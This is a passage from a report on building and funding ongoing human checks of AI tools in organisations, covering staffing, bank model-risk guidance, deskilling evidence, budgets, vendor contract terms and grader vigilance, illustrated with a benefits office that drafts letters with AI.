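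But when a contract ends, the outsiders take what they learned with them. Bourgeois and Cousins treat contracting out all evaluation work as a sign of low capacity. At their developing level, consultants still design and carry out nearly everything. At the intermediate level, the department's own staff design the larger studies and join in the fieldwork, while consultants carry them out. An exemplary department hires consultants when a project is too big for its evaluation unit, spans several departments or needs rare expertise. So a department can pay outsiders for much of its fieldwork and still score fairly well, provided its own staff decide what to measure and how.

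Bourgeois and Cousins built this ranking into their definition of capacity and didn't test whether contracted evaluations are worse. But two of the four experts who helped shape the framework were consultants, so the ranking isn't simply the view of in-house staff protecting their jobs.

If the benefits office hired a firm to grade its letters, the firm would have to learn the benefit rules and relearn them each time they changed. The caseworkers who read the tool's drafts every day would hear about its mistakes secondhand.

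Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee independence. A firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to soften its report to the manager who decides on renewal. The conflict of interest is more obvious with the vendor's own accuracy figures, because the vendor is selling the tool.

### A central unit or people in each team

The best evidence on central units comes from GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2014). GAO surveyed the performance improvement officer, the senior official responsible for tracking results, at each of 24 US agencies, and all replied. Eleven agencies had a central evaluation office, and 12 had evaluation offices in some of their component bureaus. Some had both, and 10 had neither.

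| Agencies reporting that their evaluation offices had: | Central offices (11 agencies) | Offices in bureaus (12 agencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong subject expertise | 5 | 9 |
| Strong skills in methods and data | 7 or 8 | about half |
| Independence from program offices | most | 6 |
| A stable source of money | 6 | few |

Central offices had more independence and technical skill, while offices in the bureaus knew more about the programs. Agencies with central authority over evaluation also tended to evaluate more of their performance goals. Three of the four agencies that had recently evaluated all their goals had both a central office and a single official in charge of evaluation. The seven that had evaluated none had neither.

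The survey can't show that central offices caused the difference, because leaders who value evaluation may both set up an office and order more studies. But two of those seven agencies did have evaluators in their bureaus, and GAO suggests these evaluators may have studied subjects outside the agency's main goals. A hospital could have the same problem if each department checked the AI tools it found interesting and nobody checked the scheduling tool they all share.

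But central evaluators can produce reports that nobody in the programs wants. GAO asked the officers what had improved their agencies' use of evaluation in decisions. Of the 18 who rated involving program staff in the studies, 11 found it useful to a great or very great extent, while only 2 of 17 said the same of posting reports on a website. GAO later analyzed 23 agencies' assessments of their own capacity, first published in 2022, and found that they still described both centralized and dispersed approaches.

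### Measurement specialists or subject specialists

A subject specialist has to judge each item of AI output. A statistician with no knowledge of benefits could grade 390 letters without noticing that some used last year's income limit. But an experienced caseworker who chose which letters to check might pick the strange ones, or those from a colleague with a poor reputation, and the resulting error rate would be an unreliable estimate for the other 20,000.

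When GAO asked what training agencies still needed, seven or more officers reported a great need for help turning results into recommendations, managing data and using statistics, and measuring performance. Few reported a great need for more training in research design or subject matter. Agencies often lacked the skill that connects the two, such as getting from "4 percent of letters are wrong" to "change this paragraph of the reference text."

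Of the 15 officers who rated hiring staff with research expertise, 11 called it very useful for carrying out credible evaluations. Nine of 15 said the same of consulting outside experts, but only 3 of 12 said so of external training. These are the opinions of one official per agency, and about a quarter of the officers weren't familiar with their agency's efforts to build capacity. Still, the ratings fit the other evidence that training alone is weak.

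### The banks' three lines of defense

Banks often divide risk control into three lines of defense, the arrangement ONC had in mind when it compared hospitals with banks. The people who build and use a model are responsible for it day to day. Risk managers, including validators who didn't build the model, test it and press for changes. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

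| Line | In a bank | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Users and owners | A lending team monitors the model it uses to approve loans | Caseworkers read each draft, and their manager answers for the tool |
| Independent challenge | Validators test the model before use and at intervals afterwards | Graders who answer to someone else check a monthly sample |
| Audit | Auditors check that validation is rigorous and that staff follow the policy | An auditor checks that the sample was random and that managers acted on bad results |

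In April 2011, the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a guidance letter on managing the risks of banks' models, including how to validate them. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the letter with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). One of the other two, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

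The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. Each bank decides how often to validate. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it wouldn't cover the benefits office's letter-drafting tool if a bank used it.

The regulators did keep the central idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organization to get a model changed. They add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the organization is structured. This matters for small organizations, which can't afford three separate departments but can still make sure that the person who chose the tool doesn't evaluate it.

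Banks also use models from vendors that won't reveal their code or data. The regulators still expect a bank to validate such a model, itself or through an outside party, and to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes.

In November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for examiners who review banks' use of generative AI and agents. It uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". Under the framework, the case for independent validation depends on how much harm a failure could do, not on how advanced the technology is. For instance, a simple program that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

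These documents describe what regulators consider sound practice. They contain no evidence that banks with three lines have fewer model failures than banks organized in other ways.

### Who can remove the checker

A checker's independence depends largely on whom they report to and who can dismiss them. GAO found that agencies reported using evaluations more in their decisions if their central evaluation office was independent of the programs. So managers can still listen to independent checkers, although this finding is a correlation in a small survey.

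A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to interpret the removal of a checker. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

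The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information, and colleagues can still conclude from a dismissal that it's safer to keep quiet. The disagreement is partly about what the researchers were allowed to tell an outside evaluator and how. An organization can settle those rules in writing before a dispute arises.

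The benefits office has far less to keep secret, but the same question could come up there. Suppose the monthly check finds that letters in Spanish leave out the right to appeal, and a claimants' group asks a grader whether there is a problem. The office should decide in advance who may answer and what they may share. It should also require the director to give written reasons to an audit committee or board before removing the person who runs the checks. The director could still remove someone who did the job badly, but could not quietly remove them just after a bad result.

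### When the one person who knows leaves

Ordinary staff turnover is also a threat. The US government created the post of performance improvement officer in 2007, and when GAO surveyed the officers in 2014, only one of the originals was still in the post. Half had started within the previous two years. The White House budget office had asked these officers to promote evaluation in their agencies.

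Bourgeois and Cousins count planning for evaluators' departures as part of evaluation capacity. Exemplary departments have a career path that encourages evaluators to stay and prepares successors. Departments at the two lowest levels do no succession planning and deal with each vacancy as it arises.

One enthusiastic champion isn't enough, because that person may leave. If a fifth of staff leave each year, an office with one trained grader has a 49 percent chance of losing that person within three years. With five trained graders and no replacements, the chance of losing all of them is under 3 percent. The second figure assumes that people leave independently, so it would be too low if a reorganization moved the whole group at once. The treatment organizations that kept their program after federal grants ended also tended to have more than one certified clinician.

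Records also help when a new grader takes over. If the office keeps its graded letters with the reason for each grade, the new grader can mark 50 of them, compare the results with the earlier grades and discuss the differences. At five minutes a letter, the marking takes about four hours.

### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Even checkers who stay may get worse at checking if the AI does most of the work they used to do. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that this would matter even if AI carried out every task perfectly. People would still have to decide whether the goals were right, explain decisions to those affected and change the system when necessary. They learn these skills partly by doing the work, so each task they hand over removes a chance to practice.

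Yao calls the result "capacity dissolution". An agency's letters might all be correct while fewer and fewer of its caseworkers could explain one to the person who received it. The loss is hard to notice because the early signs, such as cleaner letters and faster replies, look like progress. Yao accepts that some skills will become unnecessary and isn't defending human work for its own sake. The article is a conceptual argument with no measurements.

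Some evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

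The study wasn't randomized, and the centers did about 1,400 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those done with and without AI, compared with about 800 in the earlier one. Busier doctors or different patients could explain some of the drop. The study also measured how well doctors found growths without AI, not how well they checked the AI's work. Still, a doctor who finds fewer growths alone is probably less likely to notice one that the AI has missed.

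People who are still learning may be affected more directly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and those without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a checker needs most. The trial covered one short task, so it can't show long-term effects. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code, although they chose how to use it.

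The benefits office could have its graders write a few letters a month without the tool. Graders could also work out the right amount and deadline from the claimant's file before they look at the tool's answer. Both would give them practice, though neither study tested whether such practice prevents the loss. The risk is greatest for new caseworkers, who may never have written a benefits letter.

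### Sharing checkers between small organizations

A charity with eight employees can't have its own central unit, auditor and five graders, but it may be able to share them with other organizations. In *Interorganizational evaluation capacity building in the public, health and community sectors*, Laubek and Bourgeois (2024) describe evaluation capacity that belongs to a group of organizations. They mean the systems and structures, such as common policies, support and reporting, that let the group evaluate together and learn from the results.

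They compared four cases: Canadian federal departments, community organizations in Quebec, quality improvement projects in Danish health care, and health organizations in one region of Denmark. They tentatively conclude that each member of a group still needs its own skills and systems. Members also need joint training and projects, through which they learn about one another's work and look for solutions to common problems. So a charity can't join a group and leave all the checking to the others.

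The evidence is limited. Laubek and Bourgeois built the cases from data that earlier studies had collected for other purposes, and they had no comparison group. They also found only a few earlier studies of the subject.

When offices check an AI tool together, they save time mostly on the work around the grading. Suppose drawing the sample, preparing planted errors, sorting mistakes and analyzing the results take 14 hours a month in one office. If ten offices that use the same tool share this work, and coordinating them doubles it to 28 hours, each office contributes 2.8 hours. Each would also grade its own 39 letters from the pooled sample.

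The offices could also grade one another's letters. The graders would then know the rules but not work for the manager whose letters they are judging, which is hard to arrange within a small office. The offices would first have to remove names from the files or get legal permission to share them. They would also need an outside specialist to review the common rubric occasionally, because a misreading of the rules in it would mislead all ten offices.

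### A staffing plan for the benefits office

The benefits office is large enough to do most of the work itself. To detect a rise in errors from 2 to 4 percent, it must check 390 letters a month, which takes 32.5 hours at five minutes each. The other hours in the table are assumptions that the office should replace with its own figures after a few months.

| Task | Who does it | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
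| Grade 390 letters | Five caseworkers, 78 letters each | 32.5 |
| Grade 39 of them a second time | A different caseworker from the five | 3.25 |
| Grade the planted errors, 50 a quarter | The same five, who don't know which letters they are | 1.4 |
| Write 20 letters without the tool | The same five, four letters each | 5 |
| Draw the sample, plant errors, settle disagreements, sort mistakes, keep the record | A coordinator | 10 |
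| Check the sampling and the calculations | A statistician, hired or shared | 4 |
| Discuss the results for an hour | The coordinator, the letter team's manager and the director | 3 |
| Regrade 100 letters once a year | An outside reviewer or another benefits office | 0.7 |

The work takes about 60 hours a month, or a little over a third of a full-time job, and just over half of it is basic grading. Each of the five caseworkers would spend about one working day a month on the checks. If one left, the other four would each need to grade about 98 letters instead of 78 until the office found a replacement.

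The office has a hundred caseworkers, so a grader's share of 78 letters would include about one of their own, and the coordinator can swap that letter. Replacing one grader every quarter would renew the whole group in 15 months and always leave at least four experienced people. The second grading shows whether two caseworkers apply the standard in the same way. The planted errors show how many mistakes the group misses, but not how good each grader is, because each person would see only about 10 a quarter. Someone who caught 7 of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 40 to 89 percent.

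While grading, the five caseworkers answer to the coordinator, who reports to the director, not to the manager of the letter team. The manager still attends the monthly discussion because the letter team has to fix any problems the graders find. If the director championed buying the tool, the coordinator should report to the audit committee instead.

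## What does ongoing checking cost, and who should pay?

The benefits office's staffing plan takes about 60 hours of work a month for as long as the office uses the tool. Almost all of the cost is staff time. Program evaluation has rules of thumb for how much to budget, but they suit large programs better than a single AI tool.

### Percentage norms

Organizations often set evaluation budgets as a percentage of spending. In 2014 the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects UN agencies, suggested that they spend 0.5 to 3 percent of their expenditure on evaluation. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, adopted a target of at least 1 percent of its program spending. The US Congress has let the Department of Labor set aside up to 0.75 percent of certain funds for evaluation, but the department can spend much less.

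Canada's departments fell short of 1 percent even while they were trying to evaluate everything. They spent about 59 cents on evaluation for every $100 of spending their evaluations covered. Evaluation's share of all program spending would be even lower, because each year's evaluations covered only some programs.

A fixed percentage of spending is easy to audit, but the cost of checking an AI tool doesn't rise in proportion to spending. An office that sent 2,000 letters a month would need to grade about as many as the benefits office, which sends 20,000, so it would pay roughly ten times as much per letter sent. A fixed percentage therefore gives small organizations too little and may give large ones more than they need.

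### Program shares, central budgets and grants

The source of the money matters as well as the amount. If each program sets aside a share of its own budget, the money grows with the program, but the manager whose tool is being checked controls it and can spend it on something else in a busy month.

A central line in the organization's budget avoids that conflict and lets the organization move money toward checking the riskiest tools. But one decision can then end all the checking, much as the US government cancelled 89 education research contracts at once in 2025.

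Grants are the least stable source. Five years after the later round of US grants for treating teenagers with drug or alcohol problems, only about a third of the organizations still offered the treatment. The National Diabetes Prevention Program, also in the US, shows a similar weakness. More than 3,000 organizations have delivered it since 2012, but only around 2,000 were registered in 2022. Madrigal and colleagues, in an abstract in the *Proceedings of the 15th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2023), analyzed survey answers from 440 people who run the program. Whatever their organization's overall capacity, respondents tended to rate evaluation as a strength and stable funding as a weakness. These self-ratings come from people whose programs had survived, so they probably understate the funding problem.

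Grants suit one-time costs, such as writing the first grading rubric or training the first graders. Raghavan and colleagues, in the same proceedings, describe a trial at 24 US college counseling centers. Half the centers each trained one therapist to teach a treatment to the others, while the other half relied on a workshop, a manual and follow-up advice from an outside expert. Training through a colleague cost more, an average of $3,407 per therapist compared with $2,055 through the expert, but it produced slightly more competent therapists and allowed the centers to train new staff themselves. A grant that paid for an in-house trainer would leave the benefits office better able to replace graders after the money ran out.

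### What outside help has cost

Getting To Outcomes, the support package that improved how youth clubs ran their programs, is one of the few such packages with a published cost. In *Cost Analysis of a Randomized Trial of Getting to Outcomes Implementation Support*, Herman, Chinman and colleagues (2020) used activity logs from the Southern California trial and valued staff time at standard wage rates. Over two years, the drug-prevention course cost $27 per young person who attended when clubs ran it alone, and $177 with support.

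The support made up about 85 percent of the $177 cost, far above any percentage norm. The funder paid $110 and the clubs paid $67, which was $40 more than clubs without support paid, even though the advisers were free to them. Meetings, worksheets and data reviews take staff time no matter who employs the adviser. The cost estimates depended most on how often clubs offered the course, because each extra round spreads the same help over more people.

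Costs also varied by place. In the earlier trial, on preventing teenage pregnancy, support raised the cost per attendee from $67 to $144 in Georgia and from $106 to $314 in Alabama, where advisers traveled farther and club staff spent more time on the work. Young people's intentions to use condoms improved more in Alabama, so Georgia's cheaper version may have provided too little support. At a public cost of roughly $20,000 per teenage birth, the support would pay for itself if it prevented one extra birth per 140 attendees, but the trial couldn't show whether it did.

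Support for whole sites has a wide range of prices:

- In *Cost‐Effectiveness of 2 Support Models for a Healthy School Initiative*, four years of help cost $5,253 per school when advisers visited and $3,772 when they worked online. Staff accounted for 68 percent of both.
- In a trial for US veterans' health services, *Evaluating two implementation approaches to support a nationally mandated caregiver skills training*, the median cost of 12 months' support was $14,985 for a basic version and $18,663 for an enhanced one. Staff made up at least 94 percent of the cost. The enhanced version wasn't significantly better after a year, though some results favored it at 18 months.

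An organization that plans to hire outside help to check its AI tools could reasonably expect to pay thousands of dollars a year per site, nearly all of it for labor. The veterans' trial suggests buying the basic version of that help first.

### The running costs of an AI tool

Published cost figures for AI tools usually leave out most of the expense of checking them. In *FLARE*, Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026) present a method for estimating whether an AI tool pays for itself. In their example from stroke care, a tool flags blockages in the large arteries on scans of the brain's blood vessels, and doctors verify its findings.

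Idoko and colleagues priced each step of care by multiplying the minutes it takes by the cost per minute of the staff and equipment. A radiologist in Calgary helped them estimate a minimum, likely and maximum time for each step. The tool reduced the cost of treating a patient by about CAD 55, from CAD 12,099 to CAD 12,045. Running it cost CAD 188,338 a year, of which CAD 96,610 was for cloud computing and CAD 91,728 was one engineer's pay.

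That total leaves out license fees, because the example assumes the hospital built the model itself. It also leaves out the engineer's benefits and any independent check of the tool's results. The engineer maintains and retrains the model and monitors whether the system is working, but a working system can still miss blockages. The example counts the doctors' verification of each scan as part of the cost of care.

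If development costs about CAD 30,000, the hospital would need 3,992 patients to break even in the first year. Idoko and colleagues assume 5,000 a year, but that is roughly the number of strokes in all of Alberta, and a single hospital would see only some of them. The tool loses money in all five modeled years under their pessimistic assumptions. They present the figures as an illustration of the method, not a precise estimate.

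Every CAD 10,000 a year spent on checking the tool would raise the number of patients needed to break even by 183. At 5,000 patients, the tool would earn about CAD 85,000 a year after the first year, which is enough to pay for a modest checking routine, but at 3,000 there would be no money for one.

The method also makes the tool look like a worse investment when doctors verify more carefully, because the savings come from doctors spending less time on each scan. A hospital that used such a calculation to judge the tool should set the verification time in advance, at a level its doctors consider safe.

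Actual costs may be higher than planned. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reported in August that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer had found maintenance costs for clinical AI "far higher" than expected. Maintenance covers much more than checking, and the Mayo Clinic uses far more AI than a typical hospital. Still, if an organization with that much expertise underestimated its running costs, a smaller one should treat its first estimate as a minimum.

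### A yearly budget for the benefits office

The hours in the first five rows below come from the office's staffing plan. The hourly rates, which include benefits and overheads, are assumptions, as are the last two rows.

| Item | Hours a year | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers: grading, second grading, planted errors, writing without the tool | 506 | $45 | $22,770 |
| Coordinator | 120 | $55 | $6,600 |
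| Statistician | 48 | $120 | $5,760 |
| Monthly discussion of results | 36 | $75 | $2,700 |
| Outside regrading of 100 letters | 8 | $60 | $500 |
| Training graders and updating the rubric | 80 | $45 | $3,600 |
| Reserve: one month of reading every draft in full | 333 | $45 | $15,000 |
| Total | 1,131 | | $56,930 |

The reserve is the item an office is most likely to forget. If a bad result requires staff to read all 20,000 of the month's drafts in full, at an extra minute per letter, the response costs about as much as four months of checking. Because monthly tests sometimes give false alarms, the office has a nearly even chance of drawing on the reserve at least once a year when nothing is wrong. Without a reserve, a manager who sees a bad score has to choose between acting on it and clearing the month's work.

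Whether $56,930 meets the 1 percent norm depends entirely on what the percentage is of.

| 1 percent of what? | Assumed size | The checking budget as a share | What 1 percent would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's yearly license | $200,000 | 28 percent | $2,000 |
| Pay for the office's 100 caseworkers | $8.1 million | 0.7 percent | $81,000 |
| Benefits the office pays out | $200 million | 0.03 percent | $2 million |

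One percent of the license would pay for about six weeks of basic grading, so a procurement team that applied the norm to the contract would conclude that proper checks were absurdly expensive. Staff pay is a better base because the tool changes the work those staff do. One percent of pay would cover the checks for one and a half tools like this, but the office has eight. That would pay for the full routine for the letter-drafting tool and perhaps lighter checks on one or two others. The office should therefore base its budget on the list of tools and their risks, and use the percentage only to see whether the total looks odd.

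The checks could also save money. Suppose each wrong letter takes a caseworker half an hour of calls and corrections, which costs the office $22.50. If the error rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the extra 400 wrong letters a month would cost $9,000 a month. The routine without the reserve costs about $42,000 a year. It would save nothing in a year with no problem, but it would pay for itself in a year when it caught one such problem about five months before the office would have learned of it from complaints.

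That calculation leaves out losses to the people who got the letters. A claimant who misses a deadline, for example, may lose a month's rent. An office that counted only its own costs would therefore check too little. This is the main reason the ministry or legislature that funds the office should pay for checking as a permanent running cost and keep that money separate from the letter team's budget.

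### What the vendor should supply

Vendors could also pay, and hospitals are already asking how much they can expect from them. In *'AI is a living organism'*, Dyrda (2026) asked senior doctors in charge of information systems at Endeavor Health and at a Johns Hopkins physician group what vendors owe after launch.

A vendor can test each new version once for all its customers, which is much cheaper than having each customer test it. Only the vendor has some of the evidence, such as the date it changed the tool's instructions. The terms below are a proposal based on problems with other tools, not taken from actual contracts.

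| Contract term | Why the office needs it | What it won't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes to the model, instructions and default settings | Claude Code's quality fell while users still had the same models | The vendor can't give notice of a bug it hasn't found |
| A log of each draft, with the version and the documents the tool consulted | Staff can tell whether an error came from the tool, the reference text or an edit | Someone still has to judge whether the draft was right |
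| Access to a new version before it goes live, with time to test it | The office can run its own questions first | Fixed questions miss new kinds of letter |
| The right to return to the previous version for a set period | A bad update does less harm | The vendor may depend on another company's model, which that company can retire |
| The right to share results with other customers and auditors | Ten offices can pool their samples | Shared results may not reveal a local problem |

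The office should negotiate these terms before it signs, because it has much less bargaining power once its caseworkers depend on the tool. A small charity may have no bargaining power even before it signs, which is a reason for several charities to buy together.

None of these terms requires the vendor to report how accurate the tool is. Even an honest figure can mislead, because the vendor chooses the standard, as Epic did when it decided what counted as sepsis. A vendor also has little reason to look for errors that would lose it a sale. So the vendor should pay to produce the evidence, and the office should pay for the people who judge it. The vendor will probably include its share of the cost in the price, but the office will at least know what it is buying.

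### Small organizations and free credits

Even the cheap version of this routine is expensive for a small charity, but sharing reduces the cost considerably. If ten offices with the same tool pooled their samples and split the work of the coordinator and statistician, each would pay about $3,500 a year at the rates above, not counting training, meetings and the extra time to coordinate the offices.

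The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*, a blog post by researchers, donors and software builders, asks funders to pay for this kind of shared help. It describes two organizations, Project Tech4dev and IDinsight, that lend charities part-time technical staff. The Agency Fund and IDinsight have built Evidential, a platform that automates experiments comparing versions of a product. Project Tech4dev was building an open-source platform to track chatbot versions and monitor their performance. Some of the post's proposals would fund organizations like those its contributors work for, but the post is right that charities struggle to hire and keep engineers.

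Such platforms take over the record-keeping and statistics, but they don't replace the midwife or caseworker who knows whether an answer is correct. Central support also doesn't always get cheaper as it spreads. *Are costs optimized as scale-up of Choose to Move*, a study of a health program for older adults, found that labor was the largest cost at every stage. The central team's costs were also starting to rise in smaller, poorer organizations that were less ready to run the program.

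Free computing credits from AI companies are another common form of help. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied what such help gives evaluators. They recorded who designed 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and who controlled each project's computing, data, funding and access to models.

All 12 projects relied on temporary resources. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a test called Uhura in six African languages and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits, and several of the project's co-authors worked for OpenAI. IrokoBench, which covered 17 languages, depended on five short-term sources of support. These teams chose their own methods and published their results, but a provider could have ended their access. None of the credit programs renewed automatically, and the commercial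 ones didn't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish.

Adan and colleagues rated the teams' independence as high in only two projects. In one, Sunbird AI in Uganda had a foundation grant that paid for about 20 hours of computing on powerful processors. In the other, a group of South African universities used its own computers and some paid cloud services, and volunteers labeled the data. The teams' independence was partial at best where African researchers designed the evaluation but others controlled the infrastructure.

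That pattern is partly a matter of definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample is also small and drawn from public documents, and two of the 12 projects ran no models. But the same division of work appeared in joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise, and Singapore's ran them. The reports don't record Canada running any models either, so the cause isn't simply a lack of money. The reports also don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

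Most of these teams were testing models for general use, which can take a lot of computing. A charity checking its own tool needs much less. If it sends 2,000 letters a month and grading each one with AI costs two cents, the computing costs $480 a year. Free credits would cover that, but might make the charity dependent on the company whose model it is grading. The larger expense is the people who grade the sample, and paying them requires funding that outlasts a single project. Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year funding for institutions because the ability to evaluate usually ends when a project's money does.

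## What keeps people checking and acting on the results?

A permanent budget pays for the time to check, but it doesn't ensure that staff read carefully or act on what they find. They may think checking takes them away from their real work, or worry that a bad result will hurt them. Even those with neither concern tend to miss rare errors.

### What checking is worth to staff

In 2014 the evaluation specialist Laura Leviton challenged evaluators to name evaluation's "value proposition", meaning what an organization gets in return for its time and money. Leviton pointed out that building a lasting evaluation system is a riskier investment than paying for a single study. A charity that sets up data collection can lose the benefit when its funder becomes interested in different outcomes, or when nobody can use the data to improve anything.

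Hargraves and colleagues replied with evidence from a project that trained the staff of youth programs alongside professional evaluators for at least 15 months. They interviewed 26 staff from 15 organizations before and after the training, and reached 20 of them again a year later. The staff described 16 benefits, and many had little to do with evaluation.

| Benefit that staff described | After training (26 people) | A year later (20 people) |
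|---|---|---|
| Better program planning | 10 | 9 |
| Better or more useful evaluation | 7 | 9 |
| Stronger grant applications and fundraising | 5 | 7 |
| Ability to argue for more suitable evaluation | 10 | 5 |
| Better understanding of the program | 9 | 4 |
| Better decisions across the organization | 0 | 4 |

Staff also kept the tools that helped them run their programs. After a year, 18 of the 20 still used or valued a diagram that shows how a program's activities lead to its results. One manager used it to show employees where their jobs fitted in. By then, nobody mentioned using the formal evaluation questions, although eight people had valued them when the training ended.

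The interviewers hadn't set out to ask about benefits, and the sample is small. The benefits also came from planning evaluations, which is more interesting than grading 78 letters a month, so the benefits office would have to make sure that its caseworkers get something back from the grading. Suppose the graders find that one outdated paragraph in the reference text spoils 200 drafts a month, and each takes a caseworker five minutes to correct. Fixing the paragraph would save almost 17 hours a month, about half the time that the basic grading takes. Caseworkers are more likely to see grading as real work if somebody tells them about the time it saved.

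### Deciding, understanding and justifying

Managers can use a finding to decide what to do, to understand how a tool behaves, or to justify a decision they have already made. The sample with errors in 2.8 percent of letters overall, but 10 percent of letters in languages other than English, could be used in all three ways. A director who limits the tool to English until staff find the cause is using the result to decide. A manager who changes nothing this month but asks the next vendor about other languages is using it to understand. A director who promised in January to renew the contract and now quotes only the 2.8 percent is using it to justify that promise.

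Using results as justification isn't always bad. Graders who show the finance committee what they caught, for example, are justifying their own budget. Fundraising, which seven people in the youth-program study mentioned after a year, is also partly justification. But it's easy to mistake justification for influence on a decision. Canadian departments reported using nearly all their relevant evaluations in funding requests to the Treasury Board, where a department most wants findings that support a choice it has already made. The benefits office can make it harder to use results this way by writing down, before they arrive, what error rate would stop a renewal.

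### Accountability and learning

Funders and legislatures want evaluation to show whether an organization spent money well, while staff need it to show what to fix. The two purposes conflict when people lose budgets or promotions over bad results. In Canada, fear of a low grade made departments cautious, and publication reportedly made some reports less critical. Innovation Network's *Evaluation Capacity Building* (2019), based on 43 sources and six interviews, advises organizations to ask funders to treat bad outcomes as a chance to learn. This evidence is testimony and advice, and none of it compares an organization that punished bad results with a similar one that didn't.

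Graders can make a tool's error rate look acceptable without lying. Suppose 8 of the 16 errors in a month's sample are debatable, perhaps because the letter mentions the right to appeal but not how to use it. Not counting those 8 halves the error rate and keeps the count below the office's alarm threshold. Graders whose manager is judged by the rate will feel pressure to settle each doubtful case in the tool's favor.

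Yet many organizations might not evaluate at all without outside pressure. Alaimo, in *Program Evaluation Capacity for Nonprofit Human Services Organizations*, attributes evaluation's growing prominence among US nonprofits to calls for accountability and competition for resources. Lennie, Tacchi and colleagues, in *A holistic, learning-centred approach to building evaluation capacity in development organisations*, trace part of the interest in evaluation capacity to donors who wanted proof of impact and value for money. Such demand gets evaluation started, but it doesn't guarantee capacity, because an organization can satisfy a donor with reports it never uses itself.

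Outside contact may also keep a practice going. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pays health departments, universities and other organizations to help primary care clinics screen more people for colorectal cancer. Schlueter, Arena and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at nine of these organizations for *Promising approaches to support sustained colorectal cancer screening promotion strategies*. One university reported that clinics wanted to work with it again because it had held them accountable, and that "since we left, [their] rates have dropped".

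This is a secondhand account from a university that receives money for the work, and the study gives no screening rates to support it. Staff turnover, which another interviewee called "incredible" at such clinics, could also have caused a drop in screening. But the account fits what happened to the youth clubs and drug treatment programs after their outside help ended.

The accountability these clinics missed was mild. The funded organizations stayed in regular contact, went through the clinics' own data with them and offered technical help. Some did formal reviews, often quarterly, and told clinics at the start what to expect. The benefits office could copy this by holding people accountable for checking and responding. Each month the director would ask whether the graders finished the sample and whether every finding has an answer. The team would be faulted for missing grades but not for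 a month with 16 errors. The error rate still has to matter, because a tool that stays at 8 percent should be dropped, but the vendor should answer for it. Nobody has tested this division of responsibility with an AI tool.

### When errors are rare

Graders who are willing to report errors can still miss them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in artificial baggage scans. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

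Experts, too, can miss more cases when cases are rare. In a study described in *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, specialists missed 30 percent of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but they were no worse at telling a target from a harmless item. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect is probably overestimated, but its direction was consistent, and professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. More training in the benefit rules is therefore unlikely to solve the problem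 by itself.

The effect could make the benefits office's alarm much less likely to go off when errors rise. If the true error rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, a sample of 390 letters would contain about 16 wrong ones. Graders who missed 7 percent of those would reach the threshold of 13 about 70 percent of the time, but graders who missed 30 percent would reach it only about 30 percent of the time.

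People find it harder to stay vigilant as AI tools become more accurate. A grader finds a wrong letter about every two hours when the error rate is 4 percent, but only about every 17 hours when it is 0.5 percent. At the lower rate, someone who grades 78 letters a month would see about one error every two and a half months. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI tool becomes more accurate.

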